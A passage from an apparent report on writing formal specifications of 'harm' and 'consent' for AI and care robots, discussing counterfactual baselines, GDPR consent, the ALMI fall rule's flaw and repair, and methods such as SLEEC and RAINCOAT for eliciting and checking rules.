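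Choosing the variables includes listing the options the machine could have taken. Beckers and colleagues discuss Veronica, who breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river. Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, remarks that it seems possible to rescue someone without breaking her arm. Veronica harmed Betty if the model contains that option and the default is a safe rescue, but not if the only options are this rescue and no rescue. The result also depends on whose model is used. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI agent's expected harm relative to the agent's own internal model. Under this definition, an agent whose model has no variable for the downstairs neighbour could flood the neighbour's flat while expecting to do no harm.

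Whether an action counts as harm also depends on when the outcome is measured. A day after the amputation, the patient is worse off than she would have been without it, but within a month she would have died without it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm at each step for systems that make a series of decisions. When an action does better on average than an alternative, it harms a person at a given step if her outcome at that step is lower than it would have been under the alternative. The *harm rate* is the share of people in the same state who are harmed, and the *harm value* is the expected loss. By this definition, a vaccination harms nearly everyone at the step when it is injected. A specification writer who wants a different result has to lengthen the step or measure the outcome later.

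### Doing nothing as a baseline

ARIA's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". It settles one of the choices above and leaves the rest open. It is also ambiguous, because it could limit either of two probabilities. The first is the increase in the overall probability of a bad outcome caused by the system. Treatment 2 meets any such limit, because it lowers the death rate from 50 to 20 per cent. The second is the probability that someone dies who would have lived if the system had done nothing. For treatment 2 this probability is 10 per cent, which exceeds a limit of 5 per cent.

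Doing nothing is a sensible baseline for a controller that engineers add to a power grid that already runs without it. They know how often the grid fails on its own, and they want to be sure the controller won't make things worse. Nobody expects benefits from it, so the golf-club problem doesn't arise.

Doing nothing is a poor default for a robot that is meant to rescue people. If the ALMI robot sees its user fall and does nothing, its action matches the default, so its harm is zero. Richens and colleagues illustrate the point with their disease example. No treatment is the right default for a passer-by, who merely fails to help by leaving a patient untreated, but a doctor with a duty to give treatment 1 needs that treatment as the default. If the patient has died untreated, the probability that treatment 1 would have saved her is 0.6 in their model, so the doctor's harm is 0.6. ALMI's default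 should likewise be to call for help within the four clock ticks that its rule allows.

The baseline can also shift while the specification stays the same. Suppose a grid operator closes its old control room after the AI controller has run well for ten years. If the controller does nothing, there will now be a blackout. Almost any action is better than that, so a limit that used to be strict now permits nearly everything. Ammann already includes acceptable levels of risk among the choices that need the informed involvement of the people they affect. Those choices should also include the baseline and the date for reviewing it.

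ARIA's baseline also has trouble with simultaneous actions. Its closest philosophical relative is Daniel Immerman's Worse than Nothing Account, and Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this account fails when an agent does several things at once. A similar problem arises with fleets of agents. Suppose two AI agents each open a circuit breaker at the same moment, and opening either breaker alone would black out the city. If one agent had done nothing, the other would still have caused the blackout. Each agent therefore causes zero harm relative to its own inaction, and each could have a valid certificate of this. To catch the blackout, the specification has to compare the result of both agents' actions with what would have happened if both had done nothing.

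## Consent as an atomic specification

A surgeon may remove a gangrenous leg if the patient agrees, even though losing a leg is a pro tanto harm. Rule writers usually express this exception as "unless the patient consents", with an atom that is either true or false. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) lists questions that philosophers still debate about the word: how informed, free and competent a person has to be, what she has to do to give consent, and which actions she then permits. Whoever defines the atom has to answer these questions, or an engineer will answer them by accident while building its detector.

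### Seven conditions in one bit

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent to treatment is informed and voluntary, and comes from someone with the capacity to decide. Capacity depends on the decision. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a person with dementia who can decide whether to let a neighbour into her house, but perhaps not whether to have major surgery. A single userCompetent measure would be wrong about one of these decisions.

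There are three legal standards for what a doctor must tell a patient: what doctors customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would find relevant given her values. Even full disclosure does not guarantee understanding. Many volunteers in placebo-controlled trials don't understand that they might not receive the drug, and philosophers disagree about whether a clear explanation is enough for consent if the volunteer did not understand it.

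Threats usually invalidate consent, but pressure can be much harder to detect. Suppose a doctor asks her own patient to join a study she runs. The patient fears his care will suffer if he declines, although she hasn't said so. If his fear is well founded, the usual norm in medicine is to treat his "yes" as invalid, even though a recording of the conversation would contain only a polite question and a friendly answer.

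Consent also has a scope. Agreeing to surgery on an ear does not permit surgery on a foot, and a donor to a biobank (a store of tissue samples for research) permits many studies she has never heard of but not the sale of her data. Yet a patient who lets a clinician take blood also permits the use of a syringe made in Scotland, though she never thought about where it came from. Somebody has to decide which descriptions of an action matter, and also how long consent lasts. In another example from *The Scope of Consent*, B asks "May I kiss you?" and A says yes, but B runs out of the room and comes back after a week's holiday. Few people would think he could still rely on her answer, but the case is less clear if he only went for a forty-minute bike ride.

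With these conditions written out, the atom "p consents to r's doing x at time t" is true if, at some earlier time t₀, p agreed that r may do actions of type A, and:

- Capacity: at t₀, p was able to decide about A.
- Information: at t₀, p knew or had been told enough about A.
- Voluntariness: at t₀, nobody was improperly pressing p to agree.
- Scope: x is an action of type A.
- Duration: t − t₀ is no longer than the life of the agreement.
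- Withdrawal: p has not withdrawn the agreement between t₀ and t.

Together with the agreement itself, that makes seven conditions. If each is either met or not, there are up to 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Only one makes the atom true, and the rest make it false even though they call for different responses. If the patient misunderstood, the doctor should explain again. If she lacks capacity, the doctor should look for someone with authority to decide for her, and if she has withdrawn, the doctor should stop. A rule that contains only "not consents" gives the same instruction in all these cases.

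*Consent* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the condition that the action's content must be acceptable. Most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however well informed and willing the person was.

### What a "yes" changes

"There is a dangerous fire in the flat" describes the world. Consent also changes what other people may do. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) gives the example of a traveller, late for a flight, who asks to borrow a friend's car. When the friend agrees, the car doesn't change, but the traveller no longer has a duty to leave it alone.

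Logicians write O*x* for "*x* is obligatory", so if *x* is taking a friend's car, a traveller's duty not to take it is O¬*x*. The friend's consent turns O¬*x* into ¬O¬*x*, which means taking the car is permitted. It does not produce O*x*, since the traveller is free to take a taxi instead. Taking the car may still be wrong if the trip is trivial and the friend's family needs the car. Consent removes only one duty, so a rule of the form "consent → proceed" wrongly turns a permission into an obligation and ignores every other reason against the action.

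Words that give permission on one occasion can have no effect on another. *The Scope of Consent* distinguishes the *content* of an act of consent from its *normative scope*, the set of actions it makes permissible. Suppose a man signs a form letting someone take his prize motorbike because that person has threatened to kill him. The form's content is that this person may take the motorbike, but its normative scope is empty. Consent can also fail when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose two people jointly own something that either may sell, and one lends it to a friend without knowing that the other has already sold it. Her consent is sincere, informed and free, but it has no effect. A detector could transcribe every word correctly in both cases and still assign the wrong value to the atom.

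### Attitude, act or both

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do to give consent. On the *mental state view*, forming the right attitude is enough, for example by mentally waiving one's claim. *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, by Alexander, Hurd and Westen, defends this view. On the *behavioural view*, the person must also communicate the attitude, or at least try to.

Dougherty supports the behavioural view by comparing consent with promising. A promise creates a duty and consent removes one, so if a promise needs communication, consent should need it too. Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan compare consent with abandoning property, which they think a person can do without telling anybody. Renzo objects that each side has chosen a comparison that assumes its conclusion.

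Victor Tadros offers a different argument for the behavioural view. Duties constrain people's reasoning about what to do. Tadros argues that to consent is to intend to lift such a constraint from someone else's reasoning, and that nobody can intend this without trying to tell the other person. Renzo replies with the case of a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't reach him and doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently consents. Renzo thinks the father has consented, and that the son, although disrespectful, did not steal. He admits that many readers will disagree. His view of the case rests on a further argument that people have the power to consent because it gives them control over whether others wrong them, and this father has a use for that control.

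That argument also counts against requiring the other person to understand the message, because then a spam filter could cancel someone's consent. But the person who receives consent also needs protection, since she has to know what she is permitted to do to avoid doing wrong. Renzo therefore proposes that full consent requires both the attitude and a recipient who is sensitive to it. If the recipient is not, the consent is *defective*. It still removes the duty, but calls for some remedy, such as an apology or an explanation.

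The choice of theory matters to an engineer. Suppose a care robot has to photograph a sore on its user's leg for a doctor, and needs her consent. If she is willing, says yes and the robot registers her answer, all the theories agree that she has consented. They come apart when something is missing:

| What happens | Attitude is enough | Attitude and an attempt to communicate | Attitude and successful communication | Renzo |
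|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is willing but gives no sign | Consent | No consent | No consent | Defective consent |
| She says yes, but the microphone misses it | Consent | Consent | No consent | Defective consent |
| She is unwilling, but says "yes" on the phone and the robot takes it as her answer | No consent | No consent | No consent | No consent |

If consent is a mental state, a person's "yes" is only evidence of it, and engineers can measure how often that evidence misleads. If consent requires successful communication, it depends partly on whether the robot hears the person, so the definition has to mention the detector. A better microphone would then increase how often consent exists, as well as how often the robot detects it.

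In medical practice, consent requires some behaviour, from a signature to not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. For the photograph, the robot should also wait for an expressed "yes", and treat it as fallible evidence of what the user wants. A user who was already willing loses very little by having to say so. But when she is lying on the floor, she could die while the robot waits for a "yes".

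### What a consent record keeps

European data protection law requires an outward act. Article 4(11) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), known as the GDPR, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The person gives this indication through a statement or a clear affirmative action. (The "data subject" is the person the data describe, and the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process them.)

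Article 7 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also requires the controller to be able to prove that the person consented. A written request for consent must be in plain language and clearly separate from other matters. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal ends the permission from then on but does not make earlier processing unlawful. When judging whether consent was free, authorities must pay close attention to whether a service was conditional on consent to the use of data it did not need.

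The duty to prove consent gives companies a reason to keep records that a machine can read. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a set of standard terms for such records. It has terms for purposes, recipients and durations, and separate statuses for consent that somebody has requested, given, refused or withdrawn, or that has expired. Consent ontologies such as GConsent, which are formal lists of concepts and the relations between them, serve the same purpose. This is already far better than one bit, because "refused" and "expired" no longer share a value. But the seven conditions do not fit equally well into fields:

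| Condition | What a record can hold | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The statement or click, with its date | Whether she meant it |
| Scope | Purpose, type of data, recipient | Whether a new use fits the old purpose |
| Duration | Start and expiry dates | A change of circumstances before expiry |
| Withdrawal | Date of the request to withdraw | A request that nobody logged |
| Information | The version of the notice she saw | Whether she understood it |
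| Voluntariness | Whether the service depended on a "yes" | Fear, pressure, mistaken beliefs |
| Capacity | Date of birth, or a formal assessment | Confusion on the day |

A consent record can easily store dated events and lists of purposes. Understanding, freedom and capacity are facts about a person's state, so the record can contain only somebody's statement about them. For instance, the Data Privacy Vocabulary has a term for informed consent, but a company that attaches it to a record is making a claim about the user that software cannot check from the record alone.

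The European Commission illustrates the difficulty with an online film service that asks its customers for their sexual orientation or political beliefs along with the data it needs. A customer may believe she has to answer to see the films. The Commission calls this "tied consent" and does not count it as free. The company could truthfully record that the extra questions were optional, because the defect lies in what the customer believed.

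A missing consent record does not show that processing is unlawful either, since the GDPR allows other grounds. A specification that treats "no consent" as "not allowed" would therefore be stricter than the regulation it is meant to express. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interest", though lawyers have disputed this. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would write legitimate interest into the regulation as a ground for AI training, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus*. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

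### A robot, a fall and an unconscious user

The designers of ALMI, the home-care robot, had to decide what it should do when it finds its user on the floor. Their rule R3 uses assent as a stand-in for the user's autonomy. It starts with the ordinary case:

> when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

An exception completes the rule:

> unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes

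The robot must not call during those four minutes if the user does not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so humanAssents is false and the rule forbids the call. Calinescu and colleagues ran an automated check of the rules against the robot's purpose and found no possible run in which the robot called for an unresponsive person on the floor.

The fault comes from the "not" in "not humanAssents", which *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) glosses as the absence of consent to the call. That is the correct reading of the formula, but a reader thinking about autonomy will probably picture a user who says no. A Boolean measure gives the same value to refusing and not answering, although they are different.

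The repair adds a second measure, userResponsive. The robot gets its value by asking something like "Are you okay?" and using a neural network to check for a reply. The new rule, R3′, keeps the ordinary case and changes the exception:

> unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute

| humanAssents | userResponsive | R3 | R3′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
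| True | False | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| False | True | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| False | False | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The last row now has the right answer. The third row changed for a different reason. Rule R2 requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm went off in the first two minutes after a fall and the user had not assented, R2's whole window lay inside R3's four-minute ban, so the robot could not obey both rules. A one-minute ban always leaves time for the fire call, but it also cuts the time the robot must respect a refusal from four minutes to one, even when there is no fire. After that minute, R3′ neither requires nor forbids a call, so it no longer protects a user who has clearly said no, and it does not guarantee help for a user who says no and passes out two minutes later.

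Several other cases fall into the third row when they shouldn't:

- A user who has hit her head says "No, leave me, I'm late for school." She is responsive and does not assent, so the rule forbids the call.
- A visitor has pushed her over and is standing behind the robot, telling her to refuse.
- She says "No, I can't get up", and the speech recogniser passes on the "no".
- She is unconscious, and the robot mistakes a voice on the television for her reply.

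Part of this is easy to fix. According to Kolyakov and colleagues, a SLEEC measure can take its values from a scale instead of being true or false. An author could replace the two Booleans with one measure, userAnswer, whose values are "agrees", "refuses" and "no clear answer", and forbid the call only for "refuses". Silence and mumbling would then lead to a call. The confused user and the threatened user would still get no call, because both clearly refuse. Detecting their situation requires evidence about capacity and voluntariness, which userAnswer does not provide.

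Developers can also easily lose a repair in the next step of development. When Calinescu and colleagues describe how the finished robot enforces R3′, they write that a guardrail prevents the call "unless humanAssents holds", apart from higher-priority triggers such as fire. Read literally, this is the old rule, which leaves the unconscious user on the floor. An engineer who worked from that sentence instead of the formula would bring the fault back.

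### People who cannot consent

Ethicists justify treating unconscious patients in two ways. The first is *presumed consent*, which critics call a fiction because a patient who has never expressed a view has not agreed to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better reading of the phrase, that the patient would presumably have consented if she had been able to decide. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts such hypothetical consent as a real justification by consent, unlike appeals to what a perfectly rational person would have agreed to. The second way is to justify treatment on grounds other than consent, such as the need to save a life.

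The GDPR takes the second way, and it bears on ALMI because an emergency call passes on information about the user's health. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, allows the use of such data to protect someone's vital interests where the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, stresses in *Vital interests* that this condition applies only if the person is incapable of consenting. Thomas Helbing's *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)*, which discusses the related ground in Article 6, contrasts an unconscious patient in an emergency room with someone who can decide and refuses. As a rule, a controller cannot invoke vital interests to override that refusal, even if using the data seems sensible.

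R3′ has almost the same structure. It keeps humanAssents false for the unconscious user and calls for help on another ground, so the robot's log does not record consent that she never gave. A designer could have set humanAssents to true whenever the user was silent. The robot would still have correctly called for help, but its log would have falsely recorded her consent. However, the law tests whether a person is "incapable" of consenting, while ALMI tests whether she is "unresponsive". A conscious person may be legally incapable of consenting, which matters for a robot whose intended users have cognitive impairments.

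Adding a userCapable measure would not fully solve the problem, because refusing may require less than agreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a "no" to an intervention in one's body often counts even if the person lacks the capacity or information for a valid "yes". A confused user's refusal might therefore be enough to stop the robot from lifting her, but not to stop it from phoning someone. "Refuses" probably needs its own definition for each kind of action, rather than being defined as the negation of "consents".

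### How long an answer lasts

SLEEC's basic semantics treats the names of events and measures as unrelated symbols, so nothing connects asking for consent with having it. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, extend the language with relations between them. One of their examples is

> CollectConsent induces consentObtained

which means that consentObtained is true at any moment when CollectConsent occurs. This is correct only if the event occurs after the user has said yes. If an engineer issues CollectConsent whenever the robot *asks*, the axiom turns every question into an agreement. It also covers only the moment itself. A second relation covers what follows:

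> when CollectConsent then consentObtained until ConsentWithdraw

This specification matches Article 7 quite well, since withdrawing consent ends the permission without undoing the past. It has no expiry date, so a user who agreed to a photograph of her leg in March has still agreed in December. For consent that needs renewal, a developer could use Feng and colleagues' form for limited periods, as in "when LoginConfirmed then loggedIn for 10 minutes". Another of their axioms equates patientConsented with userConsented, for systems whose only users are patients. If the patient's daughter starts using the robot, her consent will count as the patient's until somebody removes the axiom.

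Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewal only after days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. A robot that sampled its microphone ten times a second would take about six million samples in a week. If each sample had an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a false "yes", the chance of at least one that week would be 99.8 per cent. Consent should therefore be a stored state that changes only after a definite exchange with the user. But if the robot misses "I don't want that any more", the stored state will be out of date until the user says it again.

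The fall rule, R3′, also has a timing problem. In Feng and colleagues' account of SLEEC, an "unless" clause applies if its condition is true when the event triggers the rule. R3′ is triggered when the robot detects the fall, before it has had time to ask anything. But in the failing run that ALMI's model checker found, the robot reads humanAssents five clock ticks after the fall. The two timings can give opposite results for the same user, so the definition has to state when the user's answer counts.

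Refusals need a duration too. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU member states' negotiating text would make websites wait four months after a refusal before asking about cookies again. Under R3′, a refusal lasts one minute. Both periods may be reasonable, since an unwanted cookie banner is only a nuisance, while a person on the floor may be getting worse.

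### When harm depends on consent

Suppose Bob loses $100 to Alice. If utility is measured in money and the default is that Bob keeps the $100, both formal definitions of harm give the same result whether she stole it or he gave it to her. Consent distinguishes the gift from the theft. It doesn't reduce Bob's loss, but it can remove the wrong of acting without consent. Other wrongs can remain. Renzo, for example, didn't rob his father but still treated him with disrespect.

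An author can account for consent either in the rule or in the definition of "harm". "Harm" can mean any setback, with the rule "harm ∧ ¬consent → stop", or it can mean a setback without consent, roughly as Joel Feinberg used the word in his work on criminal law, with the rule "harm → stop". The two versions stop the same actions. But when different teams write the definition and the rule, each can be sound alone and the combination can still be wrong. If "harm" means any setback and the rule is "harm → stop", the robot blocks every surgery and refuses every gift. If "harm" means a setback without consent and a hospital adds the rule "harm → report", nobody has to report injuries from surgery that the patients agreed to.

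Consent also depends on harm, because the patient has to know what harm the action might do. *The Scope of Consent* raises the possibility that a person has the power to refuse treatment when little is at stake but not when refusal would threaten her life. Coercion involves harm too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that coercing a person means threatening her with a serious loss if she refuses, measured against either her present position or the one she ought to be in. The two groups of computer scientists disagreed over the same choice of baseline. If a carer threatens to withhold a patient's meal, carrying out the threat would leave her no worse off than she is now, but worse off than she should be.

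If "harm" means a setback without consent, consent requires the absence of coercion, and coercion is a threat of harm, the definitions are circular. An author can avoid this by defining the terms in a fixed order. "Setback" comes first, as a loss against a stated baseline, with no mention of consent. "Coercion" is then a threat of a serious setback, "consent" is uncoerced agreement that meets the other conditions, and "wrongful harm" is a setback without consent. A team defining only "consent" therefore cannot finish until someone has chosen the baseline for "setback".

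## Eliciting atoms from people

*Elicitation* means finding out what people mean or require so that somebody can write it down. The people entitled to decide what "harm" and "consent" mean for a care robot include its users, their families, doctors and lawyers. Few of them have ever written a formal rule, and they use both words correctly every day but may not be able to define them.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

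Programmers ran into this difficulty in the 1970s with *expert systems*, programs that reached conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, written at Stanford, had about 500 rules for diagnosing blood infections and choosing antibiotics. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the study of expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck. A computer could apply the rules quickly, but collecting them took months of interviews between a specialist and a programmer.

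A doctor who has seen thousands of infections recognises one without going through a list of conditions, so she has no list to report. When asked for a rule, she tends to give the textbook version. She also knows the exceptions, but remembers them only when she meets a patient who fits one. The programmer writing down her rule usually knows too little medicine to notice that the exceptions are missing.

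The remedies that helped most replaced general questions with particular cases. Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN, for doctors who disagreed with one of MYCIN's conclusions. It displayed the chain of rules behind the conclusion so the doctor could find and correct the faulty rule. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared a plant pathologist's rules for diagnosing soybean diseases with rules that a learning program derived from about 300 diagnosed plants. On new plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the right disease first about 72 per cent of the time, and the program's rules about 97 per cent.

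Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed a method called *ripple-down rules*. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert supplies the right conclusion and picks a feature that distinguishes this case from the one that prompted the faulty rule. The program attaches the new rule to the old one as an exception, much like an "unless" clause in SLEEC. PEIRS, a hospital system for interpreting pathology results, grew to more than 2,000 rules this way, and a pathologist could add them without a programmer's help.

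These methods also apply to atoms, except that judgments about atoms can only be checked against what other people think, or what the same person thinks on another day. Michalski and Chilausky could count errors because a soybean plant has a particular disease whatever the expert thinks, but no laboratory test can establish whether a confused user's "no" is a refusal.

### Definitions, verdicts and reasons

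An author can ask people what consent is, whether the person in a particular story consented, or why they think so. A definition is the most convenient answer because it covers cases nobody has discussed and can go straight into a specification. But it leaves out exceptions the speaker would recognise at once, and it often relies on other undefined words. For example, "free and informed agreement" is a good definition of consent only if the reader already knows what "free" means.

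Giving verdicts on cases uses a skill people actually have, but the verdicts determine much less of a definition than they seem to. The seven conditions of consent have 128 combinations. If a panel gives verdicts on 100 of them, the other 28 are still undecided, so 2²⁸ definitions, about 268 million, are consistent with all the panel's verdicts. A verdict also depends on what the description of the case includes. If it doesn't mention the visitor standing behind the robot, the panel can't take her into account.

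Reasons can fill these gaps quickly. If the panel explains that withdrawal always ends consent, that settles all 64 combinations in which the person has withdrawn. But people don't reliably report their own reasons. In an experiment from 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality. A stated reason is therefore best treated as a proposed rule, which the author can test by asking for verdicts on new cases it covers.

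Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman built an elicitation method around reasons in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). They asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer three divisive questions, one of them from a girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to and turned the replies into a short "values card". Participants then compared pairs of cards and judged whether someone who moved from one value to the other had become wiser. Their votes form a network, the "moral graph", that records which values participants judged wiser than others for a given situation.

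About 89 per cent of participants felt that the process had represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. These results are encouraging for such divisive questions, but they measure satisfaction with the process. Someone would still have to turn a card about, for example, respecting the girl's judgement into a condition that a machine can evaluate, and the participants might not recognise the result.

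### From a principle to a rule

SLEEC's elicitation procedure comes from Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, who described it in 2022 in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. Calinescu and colleagues apply it to ALMI, the home-care robot. It moves from very general statements to particular cases in five steps:

1. *Principle.* The team lists the values that matter for this robot in its setting. It takes them from laws, ethical theories, professional codes, religious doctrines and customs. ALMI's list includes doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy.
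2. *Proxy.* For each principle, the team chooses something observable to stand in for it. For ALMI, respecting autonomy becomes obtaining the user's assent.
3. *Capability.* The team matches the proxy with something the robot can do or detect. Assent is matched with voice recognition, and the atom humanAssents enters the language.
4. *Rule.* The team writes a first rule in the form "when … then …".
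5. *Exceptions.* The team asks when following the rule would be wrong, and adds an "unless" clause for each answer.

Feng and colleagues trace the rule about opening the curtains to a similar source, a principle from England's care regulator that care services should ensure their users' privacy and autonomy. Opening the curtains on request respects the user's autonomy. The exception for an undressed user protects her privacy, and the exception for a highly distressed one puts her well-being first. Each "unless" ranks one value above another in a particular situation, which is much easier to discuss with a nurse than a general ranking of autonomy and privacy.

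Sometimes the questioning changes the robot. Lawyers may point out that users are entitled to have their data erased, so the engineers add a RemoveData function. If a function raises problems that no rule can solve, the team can remove the function.

The fifth step resembles ripple-down rules and is the strongest part of the procedure. The second step is the weakest, because choosing a proxy amounts to choosing a definition, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the proxy is a good one. For example, DAISY is a robot that guides patients through triage in an emergency department. One of its rules forbids examining a patient who has a certain religion, unless the user directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency. Presumably the team wanted to respect patients who object to being examined. The rule uses religion as the proxy, but many members of that religion may not object, and some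 patients outside it may. The exception for user direction helps only if the patient knows to speak up.

The procedure also leaves much of an atom's meaning unwritten. The "definitions" at the top of a SLEEC file give each atom a name and a type, such as "measure patientStressed", but don't specify how stressed a patient has to be. Even if the participants discussed this at length, the engineer who builds the detector has only the name to work from unless somebody kept notes.

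Calinescu and colleagues want a broad group to take part, including ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users. The work should continue until the rules and the robot's capabilities stop changing. If that never happens, the team should cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome when the alternative is a robot that violates people's norms. They have no formal test for when a set of exceptions is complete, and quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. In practice, people stop when the tools report no more problems and they can't think of another exception.

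### The RAINCOAT studies

A participant who writes two rules separately may not notice that they clash. Consider these two for a device with a low battery:

> when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications

> when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning

A muted device can't deliver a warning, so most readers see a conflict, but the SLEEC checkers treated the names for muting and warning as unrelated symbols. Feng and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge with the language model GPT-4, in a method called RAINCOAT. Their evidence dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

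RAINCOAT gives the model the names of all the atoms, the grammar of SLEEC and an explained example of each kind of relation, such as "contradicts" or "happens before". The model has to justify each verdict before giving it, because this reduced conflicting and illogical answers. Feng and colleagues initially asked for confidence scores too, but dropped them because the scores looked artificial and changed between runs. A separate program then removes proposals that conflict with others. For example, if the model proposes both that closing a door happens before locking it and that the two always happen at the same instant, the program keeps only the first. Finally, people accept or reject each remaining relation.

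For the first study, Feng and colleagues used nine existing sets of rules, covering systems such as ALMI, DAISY and a forest-protection drone called ASPEN. The model proposed 103 relations. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist judged them, taking 4 to 30 minutes per system, and a majority accepted 53. About half of these concerned pairs of events that can't happen together. With the accepted relations added, the checker found 13 new problems, all of which the judges considered real. Six were rules that could never be triggered without causing a conflict, and seven were redundant.

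The results varied widely between systems. Nine of the 13 problems were in DAISY, and six of the nine systems had no new problems. For a self-driving car project, the judges rejected 19 of 25 proposals. For a robot that helps people dress, the model proposed nothing, although the robot's 54 events and 42 measures form 2,292 pairs of two events or two measures. It would be surprising if none of these pairs were related. The study didn't measure how many true relations the model missed, so a later check that finds no problems is weak evidence that the rules are consistent.

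Each accepted relation is an axiom, so RAINCOAT helps define the atoms. But the model works from the names, so a misleading name will mislead it too. It would have found no conflict between G0034 and G0035. Even the battery example depends on a definition that nobody has written. If MuteNotifications silences only chat messages, the device can still warn its user about the battery. A proposed relation may be most useful as a question, because participants can't answer it without deciding what the atom covers.

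The second study compared ways of writing rules from scratch. It used Tabiat, a phone app that records the symptoms of lung patients, and Casper, a robot for people with dementia. The two groups had two members each:

| Method | Group | System | Rules | Conflicts | Redundant rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, manual checks | Philosopher, psychologist | Tabiat | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided steps, manual checks | Lawyer, doctor | Casper | 57 | 24 | 12 |
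| Full RAINCOAT | Lawyer, doctor | Tabiat | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Full RAINCOAT | Philosopher, psychologist | Casper | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Guidance made the lawyer and the doctor go through Casper's functions systematically, and they produced more rules than they could check by hand. The group without guidance had no conflicts, but it also considered fewer functions, and a short list of unrelated rules is unlikely to contain conflicts. With the full method, both groups repaired every problem the tool found, but this took at least twice as long as guided elicitation alone. The participants said the checks made them more confident that they had written enough rules, and those who had first worked without the checks regretted it.

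The table can't establish which method is best, because no two rows differ only in method; the group or the system changes too. Casper's total fell from 57 rules to 26, but different people wrote the two sets. All the participants also co-authored the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them apart from the people developing the method. The safest conclusion is that a careful group can easily write dozens of conflicting rules without noticing, and that software finds many of the conflicts.

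### Tools for authors

Kolyakov and colleagues ran an early trial of LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool from 2025, with eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor and a safety analyst. The participants wrote 233 rules, in which the tool found 40 problems. Their complaints about the tool were mostly practical. It didn't point out misspelt names or undefined events, so they had to guess what was wrong. When it found a conflict, it listed the value of every measure at every moment, relevant or not.

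The new version catches such mistakes and shows only the measures relevant to the conflict, which for ALMI meant three instead of 15. Four people tried both versions on different systems and took 23 to 60 per cent less time to resolve a conflict with the new one.

Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, had a language model explain each conflict in plain English and suggest two repairs. They planted conflicts in the rules for ALMI and ASPEN and gave two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology 25 minutes for each system. Each group fixed two of four conflicts by hand before time ran out, and all four with the model's help, one group in 12½ minutes and the other in the full 25.

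However, a group can remove a conflict without resolving the disagreement behind it. For example, the model may suggest deleting a rule. If a group deleted ALMI's rule about smoke alarms, the conflict would disappear, but nobody would call for help in a fire. Both studies measured how quickly people repaired the rules, but not whether the repaired rules matched what the participants wanted.

ARIA funds work on the same problem through TA1.3, a strand of Safeguarded AI on how humans and AI systems should work together on formal documents. Ammann wants tools that help people state their goals and assumptions even when their knowledge is tacit or spread over several parties. She also wants auditing tools that would show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. This is close to what TEIRESIAS and ripple-down rules did for experts, with an AI system finding the awkward cases.

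HASH, a software company, leads this work. Its tool *Brunch* interviews a user about a rough project idea in stages, from background and design to requirements and acceptance criteria, and produces a structured specification. In May 2026 HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, named *Brunch* as an example of how people and AI agents might write and elicit specifications together. The company started the public code repository in March 2026. It describes the tool as immature, does not yet recommend using it, and reports no evaluation. This kind of interview could plausibly bring out exceptions, but it still has to handle users who give different answers.

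### When people disagree

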